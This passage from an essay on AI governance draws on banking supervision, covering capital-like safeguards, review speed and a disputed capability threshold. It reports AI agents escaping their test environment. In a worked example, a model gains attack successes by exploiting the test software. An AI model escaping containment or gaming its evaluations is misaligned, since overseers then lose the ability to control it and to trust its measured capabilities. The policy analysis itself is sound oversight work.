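Even with a full set of penalties, AI supervisors would lack a safeguard as general as extra capital, which absorbs losses from any cause, including one the supervisor never considered. Monitoring and isolation work only against certain kinds of failure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds that a central bank can lend to banks whose capital proves too small, and that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread. So a mistake about risk would do more harm in AI than in banking, even if the two industries had equally good supervisors.

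### A standard rule applies when an authority rejects a model

A bank that loses permission to use its own risk model can keep lending under the regulator's standard risk weights. For AI, the equivalent fallback could be a formula or a restriction on use.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests a formula that multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between zero and one. One factor reflects how independently the model can act, and the other reflects how many systems and users it could affect. Assessors would set both from standard tables, and the developer would publish its own figure next to the standard one.

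Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of computing power and sets the factors at 0.4 and 0.25, while the standard tables give 0.8 and 0.5.

Developer's figure: 100 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10

Standard figure: 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40

If regulators also copied the output floor, the developer would have to use a score of at least 29, which is 72.5% of 40. Nobody has data showing that a model scoring 40 is four times as dangerous as one scoring 10. The standard formula for operational risk has a similar weakness, but it at least produces an amount of money that can absorb losses. An AI score provides no protection until a regulator attaches safeguards to it, and Mehta concedes that such figures could give false assurance.

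A restriction seems the better choice because it doesn't require anyone to measure the risk exactly. If an institute rejected a developer's evidence, the developer could keep selling its last approved model and run the new one only in isolation. As in banking, business would continue on more cautious terms.

Isolation can fail, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. The restriction could also put the developer behind rivals that face no similar rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer.

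### Reviewers without legal power can persuade governments

The responses to the 2014 Basel reviews suggest that peer pressure works best when a change is cheap and officials can make it themselves.

AI gives governments a stronger incentive to resist, because they want their companies to stay ahead for military as well as commercial reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. He thought the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

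They reply that rivals have accepted inspection before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But those inspections rested on a binding treaty, so they don't show that reviewers can work without legal power.

The paper's example from banking is closer. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and published the results. It could also suspend or expel members, and supervision by law came only later. An international AI body might also begin as an agreement among a few members. It would need a benefit it could withhold, such as access to shared tests, and members that valued this benefit more than the freedom to ignore the body.

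### The checks keep pace

A Basel assessment takes about a year from the choice of a team leader to publication, which is acceptable because bank capital rules usually take years to change. AI changes much faster. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, METR's data show that the length of tasks that models can complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a similar figure of 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

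Progress at some companies may be faster still. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. If task length followed the same pattern, it would double about every two months. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become over three periods.

| Period | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
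| 2 months (OpenAI's delay in understanding its agents' traffic) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months (deadline for an EU joint decision on a bank model) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months (a Basel assessment) | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The last column is calculated from an uncertain estimate, and progress may slow down. But even at the old pace, by the end of a year-long review, models could complete tasks more than three times as long as they could at the start. The tests also go out of date. METR's longest tasks take about a day, so they are of little use for assessing a model that can do a week's work.

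In banking, a slow approval traditionally does not endanger depositors, because the bank cannot use the new model to set its capital requirement until the supervisor decides. The delay costs the bank money, which gives it a reason to submit a good application. AI oversight could be slow and still safe if developers also had to wait for approval before using a new model. At present, developers use new models internally before releasing them, and no outsider has to approve that use.

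Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two figures for each generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, but they worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts the next model before anyone has resolved serious questions about the last. They would have the company announce which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

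International reviewers could also avoid the race by examining institutes instead of models. A review of an institute's staff qualifications, legal powers and record of acting on its findings would not go out of date when a developer released a new model. It would still need frequent updates, because an institute that could test last year's models might lack the tools for this year's.

### A disputed threshold

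Suppose a developer in country A tests a new model on 40 simulated attacks on well-protected computer networks. Under the developer's own policy, a model that succeeds in at least half of them reaches the threshold above which only vetted customers may use it. The model succeeds 14 times within the rules, succeeds 10 times by exploiting the test software, and fails 16 times.

| Treatment of the ten disputed attempts | Success rate |
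|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 14 of 40, or 35% |
| Left out | 14 of 30, or 47% |
| Counted as successes | 24 of 40, or 60% |

The developer counts the ten as failures and says the model has not reached the threshold. But Country A's institute counts them as successes, because exploiting the test software is itself a form of hacking, and says the model has reached it.

The developer's own reviewers have the first chance to prevent the dispute. If they had made the company choose a scoring rule before the test, it would have chosen without knowing which rule would allow a general release. After the test, they can only argue for one reading of the results to the managers who decide, and those managers want to sell the model.

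Further testing may not settle the matter. If the true success rate were 47%, the institute would need more than 1,000 independent attempts to be confident that it was below 50%. Someone must therefore decide who has the burden of proof. A bank must show that it meets the conditions for using its model. If country A copied that rule, the institute could restrict the AI model to vetted customers until the developer produced better evidence. An institute that depends on a voluntary agreement can only object, and the developer can still release the model to everyone.

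Country B now wants to know whether the model is dangerous. If the two countries had copied supervisory colleges, B's institute would see both sets of scores and could question both sides, but it would have no vote on A's decision. The institute could ask B's government to keep the model off the market there. That would protect B much less than a host supervisor's capital requirement protects a subsidiary's depositors, because a hacker in another country could still use the model against B's networks.

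An international assessment would also come too late for this model. Reviewers like those of the Basel Committee would check whether A's rules matched the agreed standard, and might find no fault if the standard did not mention cheating. Assessors like the IMF's would read the institute's files and could discover that it had found a problem but lacked the power to act. Their report would help B decide how much to trust A's institute in future, but by then the developer might have released several newer models.

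B would get more immediate help from a joint test by several institutes, with a scoring rule agreed in advance. The institutes' network has run joint tests before. But to test this model before its release, the institutes would need the developer's consent or a law in country A requiring the developer to give them access.
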